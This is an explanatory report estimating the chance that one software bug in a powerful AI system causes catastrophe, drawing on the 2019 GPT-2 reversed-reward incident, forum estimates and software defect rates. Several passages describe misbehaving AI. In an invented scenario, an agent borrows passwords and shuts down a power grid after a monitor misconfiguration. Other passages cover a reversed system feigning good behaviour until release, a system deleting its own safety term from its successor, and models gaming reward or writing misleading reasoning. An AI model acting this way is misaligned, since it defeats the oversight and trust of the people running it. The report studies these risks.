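# The probability that a single software bug in a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe, and what software failure rates say about it

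## What counts as a bug, a single cause and a catastrophe

A software bug is a mistake in code or configuration that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend. Large programs almost always contain bugs, including the programs that train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most bugs waste a few hours of someone's time. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems might do serious harm, have asked whether a single bug could cause a catastrophe by reversing what a powerful system learns to pursue or switching off the safeguards around it.

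The question arose from a bug OpenAI described in 2019, which had reversed the reward in one of its training runs. In a forum thread titled *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, users asked whether the same mistake in a much more capable system could cause something worse than human extinction. Their guesses differ by orders of magnitude. No AI catastrophe has happened that would allow a direct estimate, so an estimate has to combine how often programmers make such mistakes, how often their colleagues catch them, and what happens when nobody does. It also depends on what "bug", "single" and "catastrophe" mean.

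### Bugs and their neighbours

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault (a mistake in the code, for instance), an error (the wrong internal state that the fault produces) and a failure (when the system's service departs from what it should be). A fault can stay dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors never become failures, because the program overwrites the wrong value before anything uses it or a redundant part compensates for it.

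Other sources use the same words differently. In the international standard that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows, an error can be the human action that led to the fault, which puts it at the start of the chain. To avoid confusion, this report uses "bug" for the mistake itself and "failure" for the visible departure from intended behaviour that the bug causes when something triggers it. A count of bugs therefore doesn't measure the number of failures, let alone disasters.

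Some bugs crash the program, and developers fix them the same day. Silent bugs give wrong results without a crash or an error message. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) lists wrong gradients among them. Training software uses gradients to work out how to adjust a model, so when they are wrong, training continues but produces a different model from the one its developers meant to train. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) documented 77 reproducible silent bugs in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building such models.

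A latent bug is one that has passed review and testing and remains undiscovered in code that people use. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. According to Avižienis and colleagues, bugs can go unnoticed this long because most of those that remain in large programs need a rare combination of internal state and outside request before they have any effect.

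A badly chosen objective is different from a coding error. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for every thumbs-up from a user, and the chatbot learns to flatter. The code works as the programmer intended, but the objective was wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and contrasts it with goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns the wrong goal from a correct objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a simulated world. An agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot accompanied it and showed it the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward. It had learned to follow its partner, even though there was no mistake in the reward function,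 the code or model that scores behaviour in training so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

In practice, a bug can be hard to distinguish from a bad objective, for example when a reward function omits a case that its author never considered. One test is to ask the person who wrote the line whether they meant to write it. If they didn't, that suggests a bug, whereas a line they intended but whose consequences they didn't foresee suggests a bad objective. Some researchers use a much broader definition. *TopoMap* (2025) reports one by Humbatova and colleagues under which a deep-learning fault is any inadequacy of a component caused by a human mistake in development or training, which would include many poor training decisions. The narrow definition is safer for an estimate that uses software failure rates, because those rates mostly count coding mistakes and carry little information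 about how often people choose bad goals.

Hardware faults also fall outside the definition, since nobody wrote them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, imagined one such fault, a cosmic ray that flips the sign of an AI system's goal just as a typing error could. The documented problem is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without raising an alarm. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), radiation and other sources of transient faults rarely cause it on Earth, and other cases come from ageing parts and manufacturing defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most cases in large training runs to defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The size of the initial error is a poor guide to the damage. *TrainSDC*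 (2026) found that some large deviations fade as training proceeds, while other faults bias later updates and have lasting effects.

A faulty chip can have consequences like those of a silent bug, but the defences differ. If two identical machines run the same calculation, a faulty chip in one will make their answers disagree, whereas a bug will not, because both machines run the same faulty code. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that identical copies protect against physical faults, but that reproducible design mistakes call for separately designed versions.

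### How developers build an AI system, and where a bug can enter

A current AI system consists of a neural network and the ordinary software around it. The network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. People don't write this behaviour by hand, but they do write the code that shapes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides that work into stages.

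Developers begin by collecting data and filtering out harmful material and duplicates. A bug in a filter could leave some of these in. In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, which are mainly text for a language model, while software adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A bug that crashes the run is expensive but easy to notice. A bug that miscalculates gradients or skips part of the data may show up only as a somewhat worse model.

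Post-training turns the result into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question or carries out a task, the reward function scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the weights based on the score. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as one for mathematics or code. A bug probably has a larger effect here than anywhere else. A wrong sign, or a checker that accepts blank answers, changes what earns reward, and training then optimizes for the mistake as efficiently as it would have for the goal.

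Developers alternate between training a model and testing what it can do and how it behaves. Test code has bugs too. If a tool in the test environment is broken, a model may fail a dangerous task for that reason alone and look safer than it is.

The next stage is integration, in which developers surround the model with content filters and with scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. They then release the system to customers or use it inside the company. A configuration bug at this point might give the model permissions it should not have or leave a filter disconnected. Monitoring follows deployment, and a bug in the monitoring does no harm by itself but can hide harm that comes from elsewhere. Every later update brings new code and new chances for a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers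 build and safeguard the most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, is a safeguard that is unusually easy to damage by accident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers check this text for signs of bad intent, because models that exploit flaws in their reward functions often write openly that they are doing so. Reading it can also expose bugs in evaluations. The text is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, and training can make it less reliable. If the reward function scores the reasoning as well as the outcome, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good whatever it goes on to do. A bug that passes the chain of thought to the reward function could therefore weaken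 the safeguard while the model's answers look the same as before.

### Three readings of "single bug"

Avižienis and colleagues define a single fault as one caused by one harmful human action or one adverse physical event. This definition is enough for counting faults, but it does not establish when one fault counts as the cause of a disaster. They also observe that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several coexisting faults. A claim that a single bug caused a catastrophe could mean that the bug was the only cause, that it was sufficient to cause the catastrophe while everything else worked as usual, or that it was the trigger in a chain of other weaknesses.

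An invented case shows how much these can differ. A company uses an AI agent to maintain its computer network. A monitoring program gives each of the agent's actions a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.9. The agent learned in training to borrow passwords when a task stalls, and about once a month the monitor blocks an attempt. Then an engineer mistakenly sets the threshold to 9 instead of 0.9, so the monitor no longer blocks anything. The company skips its weekly alarm test. It has also left a password for a regional electricity grid's control system on the network, against its own rules. Ten days after the threshold change, the agent borrows that password and shuts the grid down in midwinter, and several thousand people die.

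Whether a single bug killed them depends on what "single cause" means. If the bug has to be the only cause, it did not, because the power would have stayed on if any one of the agent's habit, the skipped test or the stray password had been missing. Taken strictly, this reading puts the probability near zero for any disaster, since every event has more than one cause. If the bug has to be the trigger, it did kill them, because the arrangement had held for months and failed after one typing error. If the bug has to be sufficient under normal conditions, the answer depends on what "normal" means. In a company that follows its own rules, the typo would have lasted a week at most and the agent would have found no password to the grid. If most companies skip tests and leave passwords exposed, the typo was enough.

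The choice of definition affects what we can infer from past accidents. Anyone who counts the accidents that bugs triggered and treats the result as the rate at which bugs are sufficient to cause accidents will overestimate the danger that one bug poses to a well-run system. But one bug could plausibly be sufficient even in a system with several layers of safeguards. If the reward code, the evaluations and the monitor all rely on the same faulty library, one bug disables all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is probably the most plausible way for one bug to defeat safeguards that look separate.

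### What counts as a catastrophe, and per what

In reliability engineering, Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude, so an insulin pump that kills one patient has failed catastrophically. Writers on global risk set the bar far higher. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's loose definition, which the forum essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* adopts, requires serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and excludes an event that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage. The midwinter blackout would be a serious accident but not a catastrophe under this definition. For this estimate, catastrophes range from serious damage on a global scale to human extinction.

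Extinction is a clearer marker than existential catastrophe, which is a broader notion. Bostrom's original definition of existential risk, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, also covers outcomes that permanently and drastically reduce the potential of intelligent life. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) writes of existential catastrophe that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to".

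Yudkowsky uses the term "hyperexistential catastrophe" for an outcome worse than everyone's quick death, such as suffering on a vast scale. The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* requires negative value "on an astronomical scale" as well as the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Such outcomes need their own probability estimate. In Yudkowsky's view, most simple goals would lead a sufficiently powerful system merely to kill people. To do worse, the system would have to contain some representation of what people value or dread, and then pursue what they dread or the opposite of what they value. Far fewer goals seem to meet that condition.

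A probability also needs a unit. "One in a million" might refer to one bug, one training run, one AI system over its lifetime, or one year of AI development worldwide. For illustration, if each bug has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe and a system contains a thousand bugs, the chance per system is about one in a thousand. With twenty such systems a year, the chance is about 2% per year. The choice of unit can therefore make the same belief sound negligible or alarming. The arithmetic assumes that the bugs are independent, which they won't be if the systems share a library. Shared bugs make it less likely that at least one system fails and more likely that several fail together.

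### From bug to catastrophe

Five things have to happen for a bug to cause a catastrophe. First, somebody writes the bug. Second, it survives review and testing. Third, it makes the system harmful rather than useless, which most bugs in training code presumably do not. A participant in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* had accidentally reversed an objective many times and got systems that failed to learn anything. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the coloured spheres, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent when it saw everything upside down, while the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored worse than it would have by acting at random. Fourth, the harmful behaviour goes unnoticed for long enough, since people who notice it can usually stop the run or switch the system off. Fifth, the harm becomes global and irreversible.

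The estimate multiplies the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Review removes most bugs that cause crashes, so those that remain are disproportionately silent, and monitoring is least likely to notice silent bugs. Multiplying the average rates for all bugs at each step will therefore probably give too low a number.

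## The reversed-reward bug of 2019 and the first estimates

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to write in styles that people liked. During one run a coding mistake reversed the reward, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. A slightly different mistake would have produced a useless model instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident in a short passage near the end, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives almost the same account.

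### What the model was supposed to learn

GPT-2 was meant to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful tone. It received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 24 more. Paid labellers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations at a time. They were also told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its tone was positive.

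The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores a continuation higher the more likely people are to pick it. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 so that its continuations scored higher. When the code worked, 5,000 comparisons were enough to make GPT-2 write cheerful continuations. According to OpenAI, labellers preferred these to the original GPT-2's continuations 88% of the time.

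A model that trains on the score alone tends to drift into nonsense that happens to score well. In a test run without any restraint, GPT-2 continued a sentence about a woman's love with a string of exclamation marks and the word "easily" over and over. To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The original model writes y after x with probability ρ(y|x), and the model in training writes it with probability π(y|x). If training has made a continuation more likely, the logarithm is positive and the model loses reward in proportion to β.

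The average of the logarithm over everything the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call the second term the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the output varied and stops the model from producing text for which the reward model's scores mean little. It also keeps the writing coherent and on topic, which the labellers did not judge because they were rating only style.

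The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

It is the original GPT-2, reweighted towards high-scoring continuations. Text that the original would almost never generate stays rare unless its score is very high.

### Why the output was fluent

The bug came from a refactor, a rewrite meant to tidy code without changing what it does. It flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues report that the penalty still kept the model's text natural, even though a reversed penalty should reward the model for abandoning natural language. The most likely explanation is that the code reversed the combined reward R, which already contained the penalty, and also reversed the penalty within R. The two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so the model trained on −r(x, y) with the penalty intact.

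A toy example shows how much the best strategy depends on which signs change. Suppose the original model can write only three continuations: a cheerful one with probability 0.9, an offensive one with probability 0.0999 and gibberish with probability 0.0001. The reward model scores them +2, −2 and 0, and β is 1. The best strategy under each combination of signs is as follows.

| Training objective | Cheerful | Offensive | Gibberish |
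|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| Score reversed, penalty intact | 14% | 86% | 0.01% |
| Score intact, penalty reversed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both reversed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Once the penalty has become a bonus, the model gets the most reward by producing the text that the original model rated least likely. In the toy example, the bonus for gibberish is log(10,000), or about 9.2, which outweighs any difference in score. The bonus would have been far larger in the real system. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a continuation as unlikely as 24 tokens drawn at random would bring a bonus of about 260 times β.

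The intact penalty still allowed a large change in the model's output. In their sentiment runs, the researchers adjusted β to hold the KL divergence at about 10. A model can stay within that limit while writing only a kind of text that the original model produced once in 22,000 attempts. If the faulty run used the same setting, its output could have become entirely explicit and stayed as fluent as before, even if GPT-2 had very rarely produced explicit passages.

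The model settled on explicit text because labellers had been instructed to avoid it. The reward model therefore gave such text very low scores, which the reversed objective turned into the highest rewards available. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output", which is fair by the reward model's scale, though the practical harm was a wasted training run.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only once training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers can pull to stop production. It would have let any labeller halt the training. This suggestion implies that labellers were seeing the model's output as it trained, as they did in runs where the researchers kept collecting new comparisons. If so, people saw the failure in time but had no way to stop it.

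### The estimates of 2020

The following year a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, started the thread on hyperexistential catastrophe. The user had assumed that such an outcome would require an extremely unlikely accident. The user asked whether work on teaching AI systems human values might do more harm than good if an ordinary bug could cause such a catastrophe in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

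The lowest estimate in the replies, under one in a million, came from the participant whose own accidentally reversed systems had failed to learn. It was the chance that a blank-slate system, one that knows nothing when training starts, would kill everyone before anybody noticed something wrong, assuming the developers had already trained it on the reverse of their objective. The participant did not go lower partly because they distrusted extremely small probabilities in general.

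The same participant thought a catastrophic sign error was possible in a different case, where a system already knew a great deal about the world and its developers then inserted a goal as code that the system followed literally. The participant seriously doubted that developers would build AI this way. If they did, a reversed sign would be one instance of the larger problem that nobody knows how to write down the right goal.

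In another reply, a participant put their earlier estimate of the risk at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. The argument about blank-slate systems lowered it to about 1 in 30,000. The participant reconstructed the earlier figure, because they had no definite number in mind before the discussion and remembered only that the argument had lowered their estimate roughly tenfold.

The estimates of one in a million and 1 in 30,000 are hard to compare. The lower figure is the probability of extinction given a reversed objective. The higher one is for "such a catastrophe", apparently the outcome worse than extinction that started the thread, and seems to include the chance that the bug occurs at all. Neither has a stated unit, such as per training run. If only one training run in a thousand had a reversed objective, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction after a reversal would mean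 a one-in-a-billion chance per run.

Participants also disagreed about whether numbers this small should affect decisions. One held that even one in a million was too high for an outcome so bad, and that the fix took little effort because programmers only had to look out for sign errors. The participant with the lowest estimate replied that nobody should act on a number chosen out of discomfort with smaller ones, and that telling machine-learning researchers to worry about flipped signs would mostly persuade them that AI risk was a crank concern. It is also hard to show that anyone can tell one in a million from one in a billion. This participant asked whether a person could make a million statements of this kind and be wrong only once.

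### Which arguments still apply

One argument for a very low probability was that everything except the sign has to work almost perfectly. The system would need great skill at achieving its goals and an accurate picture of what people value. The 2019 run shows that a reversal can work on a small scale with much less. GPT-2 was a crude system, and its reward model had learned from noisy data. Two labellers who saw the same four continuations agreed on the best one only 38% of the time. The reversed run still produced text that the labellers had been told to reject.

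The argument has more force for a catastrophe, where power and accuracy matter, but part of it has weakened since 2020. During pretraining, before any reward function exists, a current model learns a great deal about what people want and fear, so that knowledge no longer has to come from a nearly perfect reward. The reward still has to train the model to act on that knowledge. If a developer reverses the reward for passing a software test, the most direct result is a model that writes broken software. One participant made this point about a future GPT-style programmer, saying that a reversed version would produce garbage code and be mostly harmless.

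Participants put more weight on the claim that the error would show early and somebody would switch the system off. The 2019 model did go wrong early, but nobody who could stop it was watching. The fuller argument is that a blank-slate system would misbehave before it was competent enough to hide it. Someone asked whether a reversed system might pretend to behave well until its release, and a respondent answered that deception takes skills a system needs time to learn. The exception would be a system that already had its abilities when it received its goal, but the respondent thought AGI was unlikely to be built that way.

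The estimate of one in a million assumed a system that starts reinforcement learning as a blank slate, so it never covered the incident that prompted the question. GPT-2 had already learned to write from a large collection of web pages. Current systems are even further from a blank slate, because they can write software and plan over many steps before reinforcement learning starts. They are closer to the exception, but they don't match it exactly, because reinforcement learning doesn't insert a finished goal that the model reads literally. It changes the model's behaviour a little at a time, and a model that starts out well behaved would probably get visibly worse before it became dangerous. Developers would have a chance to notice, depending on their monitoring, but they can no longer assume that the model will be too weak to conceal anything during that period.

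In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the AI safety researcher argues that if AI improves gradually, systems will probably fail in smaller ways before any fails in a way that causes extinction, and developers can learn from the smaller failures. The GPT-2 bug fits this pattern fairly well, since it did little harm and led the researchers to propose a stop mechanism. But a stop mechanism will help with later systems only if their developers install one and give somebody the authority to use it.

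Part of this defence does not apply to errors that arise after release. In a related discussion, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described one in which a programmer changes the meaning of a yes-or-no database setting but forgets to update some of the programs that read it, and a system still learning from live data begins to pursue the opposite of its target. Someone objected that developers capable of building a safe AGI would have tools to catch this. The reply was that many organisations have careful developers and automated tests, and that disasters happen when all of them fail at once. The blank-slate estimate does not cover such an error, because the system would already be capable and connected to the world when the sign changed.

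The argument that most sign errors merely disable a system has held up better. Learning software contains many signs, and few of them encode the goal. For instance, some systems receive a bonus for trying new strategies, and if that bonus is reversed, the system avoids anything new and may never learn much. A participant compared this with the code that ranks forum comments. Reversing the sort order puts the worst comments on top, whereas reversing the effect of an upvote brings up comments that nobody has voted on, which is odd but much less bad.

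The toy example also supports this, since two of the three faulty combinations yield gibberish. But this argument justifies lowering the probability only modestly, perhaps by a factor of ten or a hundred, and not to near zero. Developers notice gibberish, fix the code and retrain, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that leave the system working, as the double reversal of 2019 did. Researchers have since tested deliberately faulty rewards on more capable models, which gives better evidence than counting combinations of signs.

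The best argument for concern was that such a bug had already happened at a major AI company. One participant expected greater care in future to reduce the probability by only a factor of ten or so. The incident is good evidence about the early steps towards a catastrophe, since somebody wrote the bug, it got past whatever checks OpenAI applied to the refactor, it left the model competent, and nobody stopped the run. How often this happens is harder to estimate, because the number of comparable training runs is unknown and researchers are more likely to publish a striking failure than a dull one. The incident also provides no evidence about whether a misbehaving model would go on to cause global harm. The person who gave the lowest estimate expected the same bug to happen again but doubted that it would have a large impact on the world.

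### Keeping the design away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of defence in 2017. His principle of separation from hyperexistential risk is that developers should choose designs in which no small error leads to an outcome worse than death. Suppose an AI system contains a complete and correct description of human values, in the form of a function V that assigns a number to every possible future, and is built to make V as large as possible. A single changed sign would make the system minimise V instead, and it could use V to identify exactly which futures are worst by human values. The same description would help a blackmailer, because the future with the lowest V is the most effective threat against a system that maximises V.

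Yudkowsky thinks any AI system powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that could destroy it, much as a calculator that answers 34 is close to one that answers −34. Developers therefore can't design such a system to be far from ordinary catastrophes, and can only try to prevent the error that would cause one. He thinks a design can stay far from outcomes worse than death, because they are a much smaller set of possibilities.

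He considers an obvious patch, which is to give the system a decoy. The developers add a second term W, so that the system maximises U = V + W, and W makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome. His example is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If a fault reverses U, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which kills everyone but does nothing worse.

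Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail because a sufficiently intelligent system would remove it. The system would recognize that people have no reason to produce the paper except that W names it, so the best way to prevent them from producing it would be to delete W from the next version of itself. That version would have no decoy. As a possible repair, he suggests making the decoy an event that people don't care about but that would occasionally happen anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. The developers would also have to set the weight of W so that the system spent only a little effort on avoiding the event.

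A participant in the 2020 discussions noticed another weakness. The decoy works if the fault reverses all of U, but not if it reverses only V. In that case the system maximises −V + W, so it seeks the worst outcome for people and still avoids the paper. The GPT-2 bug had this form in effect, because it reversed the score and left the other term unchanged.

The same participant passed on an idea from Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher. The idea is to multiply the value function V, which ranges from 0 to 1, by X, a trivial feature of the world that the system can set to 1 or −1. A system that maximises XV sets X to 1 and a reversed system sets X to −1, but both make V as large as they can, so they aim for the same good future. This protects against a reversal of the whole product, but again not against an error inside V.

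Yudkowsky's preferred solution is never to give an early AGI a complete account of human values, least of all the part that says which fates are worse than death. The system would carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects on the world, apart from those its operators had approved. A reversed sign could still make it lethal, but it would have no description of anything worse to aim at. On this view, developers should not make learning all of human values the goal of an early system, which is why the LessWrong user worried that some safety research might backfire.

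This advice is harder to follow with language models. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of which describes what people dread, so their weights contain this information whatever developers put in the reward function. Developers can still limit what the reward function distinguishes. Yudkowsky suggests that people labeling examples for a system should give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad".

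Giving everything terrible a single label should keep a reward model from learning which terrible outcome is worst, as long as nobody has to choose the lesser of two. Yudkowsky himself warns that even then a simple accident might lead a system to recover the full ranking. OpenAI's labellers did something slightly similar when they picked the best of four continuations without ranking the other three. The reward model still learned a scale from best to worst, because text that kept losing received lower and lower scores.

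## How many bugs ordinary and machine-learning code contain

To estimate the risk, we need to know how often programmers write bugs and how many remain when the code goes into use. The usual measure is defect density, the number of bugs per thousand lines of code. Published figures range from about 0.04 to 25, partly because programs vary widely in quality and partly because people count different things.

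### What defect densities measure

The largest samples come from static analysis, in which a tool reads source code without running it and flags patterns that are usually mistakes. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015) reports that Coverity's tool found 0.61 defects per thousand lines, excluding comments and blank lines, in 500 million lines of open-source code and 0.76 in 9.1 billion lines of commercial code.

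These figures depend on the tool as well as the code. Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity* gives Coverity's 2011 figures as 0.45 defects per thousand lines for open-source code and 0.64 for proprietary code. Coverity had just introduced an analysis engine meant to find more defects in any given program. By 2014, its open-source sample had grown from 37 million lines to 500 million, so the rise in the open-source figure from 0.45 to 0.61 doesn't show that open-source programmers got worse.

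A tool also misses mistakes that it isn't designed to detect. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed until 2014. OpenSSL's Tim Hudson told Synopsys that his team used Coverity's tool to look for similar mistakes after its makers updated it, which suggests that the earlier version couldn't detect them. Such a tool would probably also miss a reversed sign, because the code is valid with either sign.

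The Space Shuttle's flight software had far fewer bugs per line than ordinary code. It had about 420,000 lines, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996). Its developers recorded every fault found, how long it had existed and why earlier checks had missed it. NASA then typically had six to nine months to check each release before it flew.

A National Academies review counted 16 errors of the most severe class in versions released since 1981. Eight of these remained in code that flew, though no flight triggered them. Twelve less serious errors did occur in flight. Together, these 20 errors come to about 0.05 per thousand lines, a rough figure because they accumulated over many versions of a changing program. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied the same software and concluded that some traditional measures of defect detection don't apply to a program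 with so many releases.

Figures from two other sources have weaker support. *Ada success story in IEEE Software* (Rogers, 2002) quotes a developer's claim of 0.04 defects per thousand lines after delivery. *Software Engineering*, a teaching slide from Hofstra University, gives unsourced rules of thumb of 25 bugs per thousand lines for standard software and 2 for good software.

The expected number of bugs is the density multiplied by the program's length in thousands of lines. The last column below gives this number for a hypothetical training program of 500,000 lines.

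| Source of the density | What it counts | Bugs per 1,000 lines | Expected bugs in 500,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstra University, standard software | All bugs, by rule of thumb | 25 | 12,500 |
| Hofstra University, good software | All bugs, by rule of thumb | 2 | 1,000 |
| Synopsys, commercial code | What one tool flags | 0.76 | 380 |
| Synopsys, open-source code | What one tool flags | 0.61 | 305 |
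| National Academies, Shuttle | Gravest errors in flown code, and lesser ones that occurred in flight | 0.05 | 25 |
| Rogers, one delivered system | Defects after delivery | 0.04 | 20 |

AI training code probably belongs nearer the middle of this table than the bottom, since it changes quickly and few developers can spend half a year checking each version. At 0.76 to 2 bugs per 1,000 lines, the invented program would contain 380 to 1,000 bugs. The code that computes a reward is much shorter, and 300 lines of it would contain 0.2 to 0.6 bugs on average at the same densities. A company that writes many reward functions should therefore expect to get some of them wrong.

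### Why a bug count is not a failure rate

A program with hundreds of bugs may still fail rarely. In a 1984 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, Edward Adams of IBM modelled each bug as causing problems at random, at its own rate. Most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a relatively small number of high-rate bugs, which turned up early in the software's life. Fixes also introduced new bugs, and most bugs that turned up only after hundreds of months of use were so unlikely to recur that a typical user did better to wait for a failure before installing the fix.

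If bug number i causes λᵢ failures per year of running, the whole program fails at the rate

Λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

Suppose a program has 100 bugs. Two of them each cause one failure a year, and the other 98 each cause one every thousand years. The program fails about 2.1 times a year. Fixing the two frequent bugs would remove 95% of the failures but only 2% of the bugs. Fixing the other 98 instead would cut the defect density by 98%, but the program would still fail about twice a year.

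The National Research Council treats the Shuttle software's fault density as proportional to how often it fails. This works only if the mix of bugs that cause frequent failures and bugs that cause rare ones stays the same, but testing changes the mix because it tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Orr (2015) reports a direct estimate that, by the STS-133 mission, the risk of a flight-software error causing a catastrophic failure during ascent was 1 in 4,400, compared with an overall risk of 1 in 90 of losing the crew and vehicle. Knowing that eight grave errors flew is not enough to calculate the software risk, which depends on how likely a flight was to trigger one.

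Adams's result is less reassuring for AI systems, for two reasons. First, a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. If 10,000 copies ran for a year, the 98 rare bugs in the example would cause about 980 failures in total. Second, IBM's customers reported the frequent bugs because they could see the problems, but a reversed reward, which affects every step of training, may go unreported if nothing crashes.

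### Old bugs in heavily reviewed code

In 2026, people searching code with AI models found that many more bugs had survived years of review than earlier counts suggested. They were looking for vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker can exploit, so their totals leave out most ordinary bugs.

According to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the developers of the web browser Firefox fixed 22 security bugs after using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They then fixed 271 more in a single release after using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The recent fixes it describes include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month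 in 2025, mainly because it had a better way of searching. Mozilla doesn't think it has found all the bugs.

Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger it. It usually doesn't build a working attack to confirm the danger. One such bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker also has to get through other layers of defence. In Mozilla's logs, the models repeatedly tried one way around these layers and failed because Mozilla's engineers had already closed it with a design change.

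OpenSSL had years of scrutiny after Heartbleed, including scans with Coverity's tool. In January 2026 its maintainers still fixed 12 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities, some dating from 1998, according to TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem*. One cut data short while handling digital signatures, without an obvious runtime error.

A low defect density doesn't rule out a severe bug either. In Coverity's 2011 study, version 5.3 of the web programming language PHP was among the cleanest programs, at 0.20 defects per thousand lines. *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that two teams independently found a pair of flaws in PHP's core engine that let an attacker run code on a server. The faulty code was more than a decade old.

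Old code may also have been read less than its reputation implies. Niels Provos, who wrote the OpenBSD code with the 27-year-old bug, said nobody knew when a person had last looked at it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*. Mythos found the bug and several dozen other issues in two days, using about $20,000 of computing. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that the security company depthfirst found 21 unknown vulnerabilities in FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines for around $1,000. That is 0.014 per thousand lines, below even the Shuttle's figure, but only because a single search for exploitable flaws leaves out FFmpeg's other bugs.

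The largest totals are the least certain because many raw findings may be duplicates or false alarms. Anthropic's model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. According to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them. A GitHub and Microsoft pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

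Palo Alto Networks claims the most vulnerabilities, saying its system NOVA found 14,090 in 3,915 projects. It says 92% were of kinds that don't cause a crash, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) points out that the company had not named any affected project, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. If the claim is even roughly right, older automated tools missed most of these bugs because they relied on crashes.

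### Studies of machine-learning bugs

Researchers who study machine-learning code usually collect bug reports and sort them by type. They rarely calculate bugs per line of code, so their results are each type's share of known bugs and can't go into the table above.

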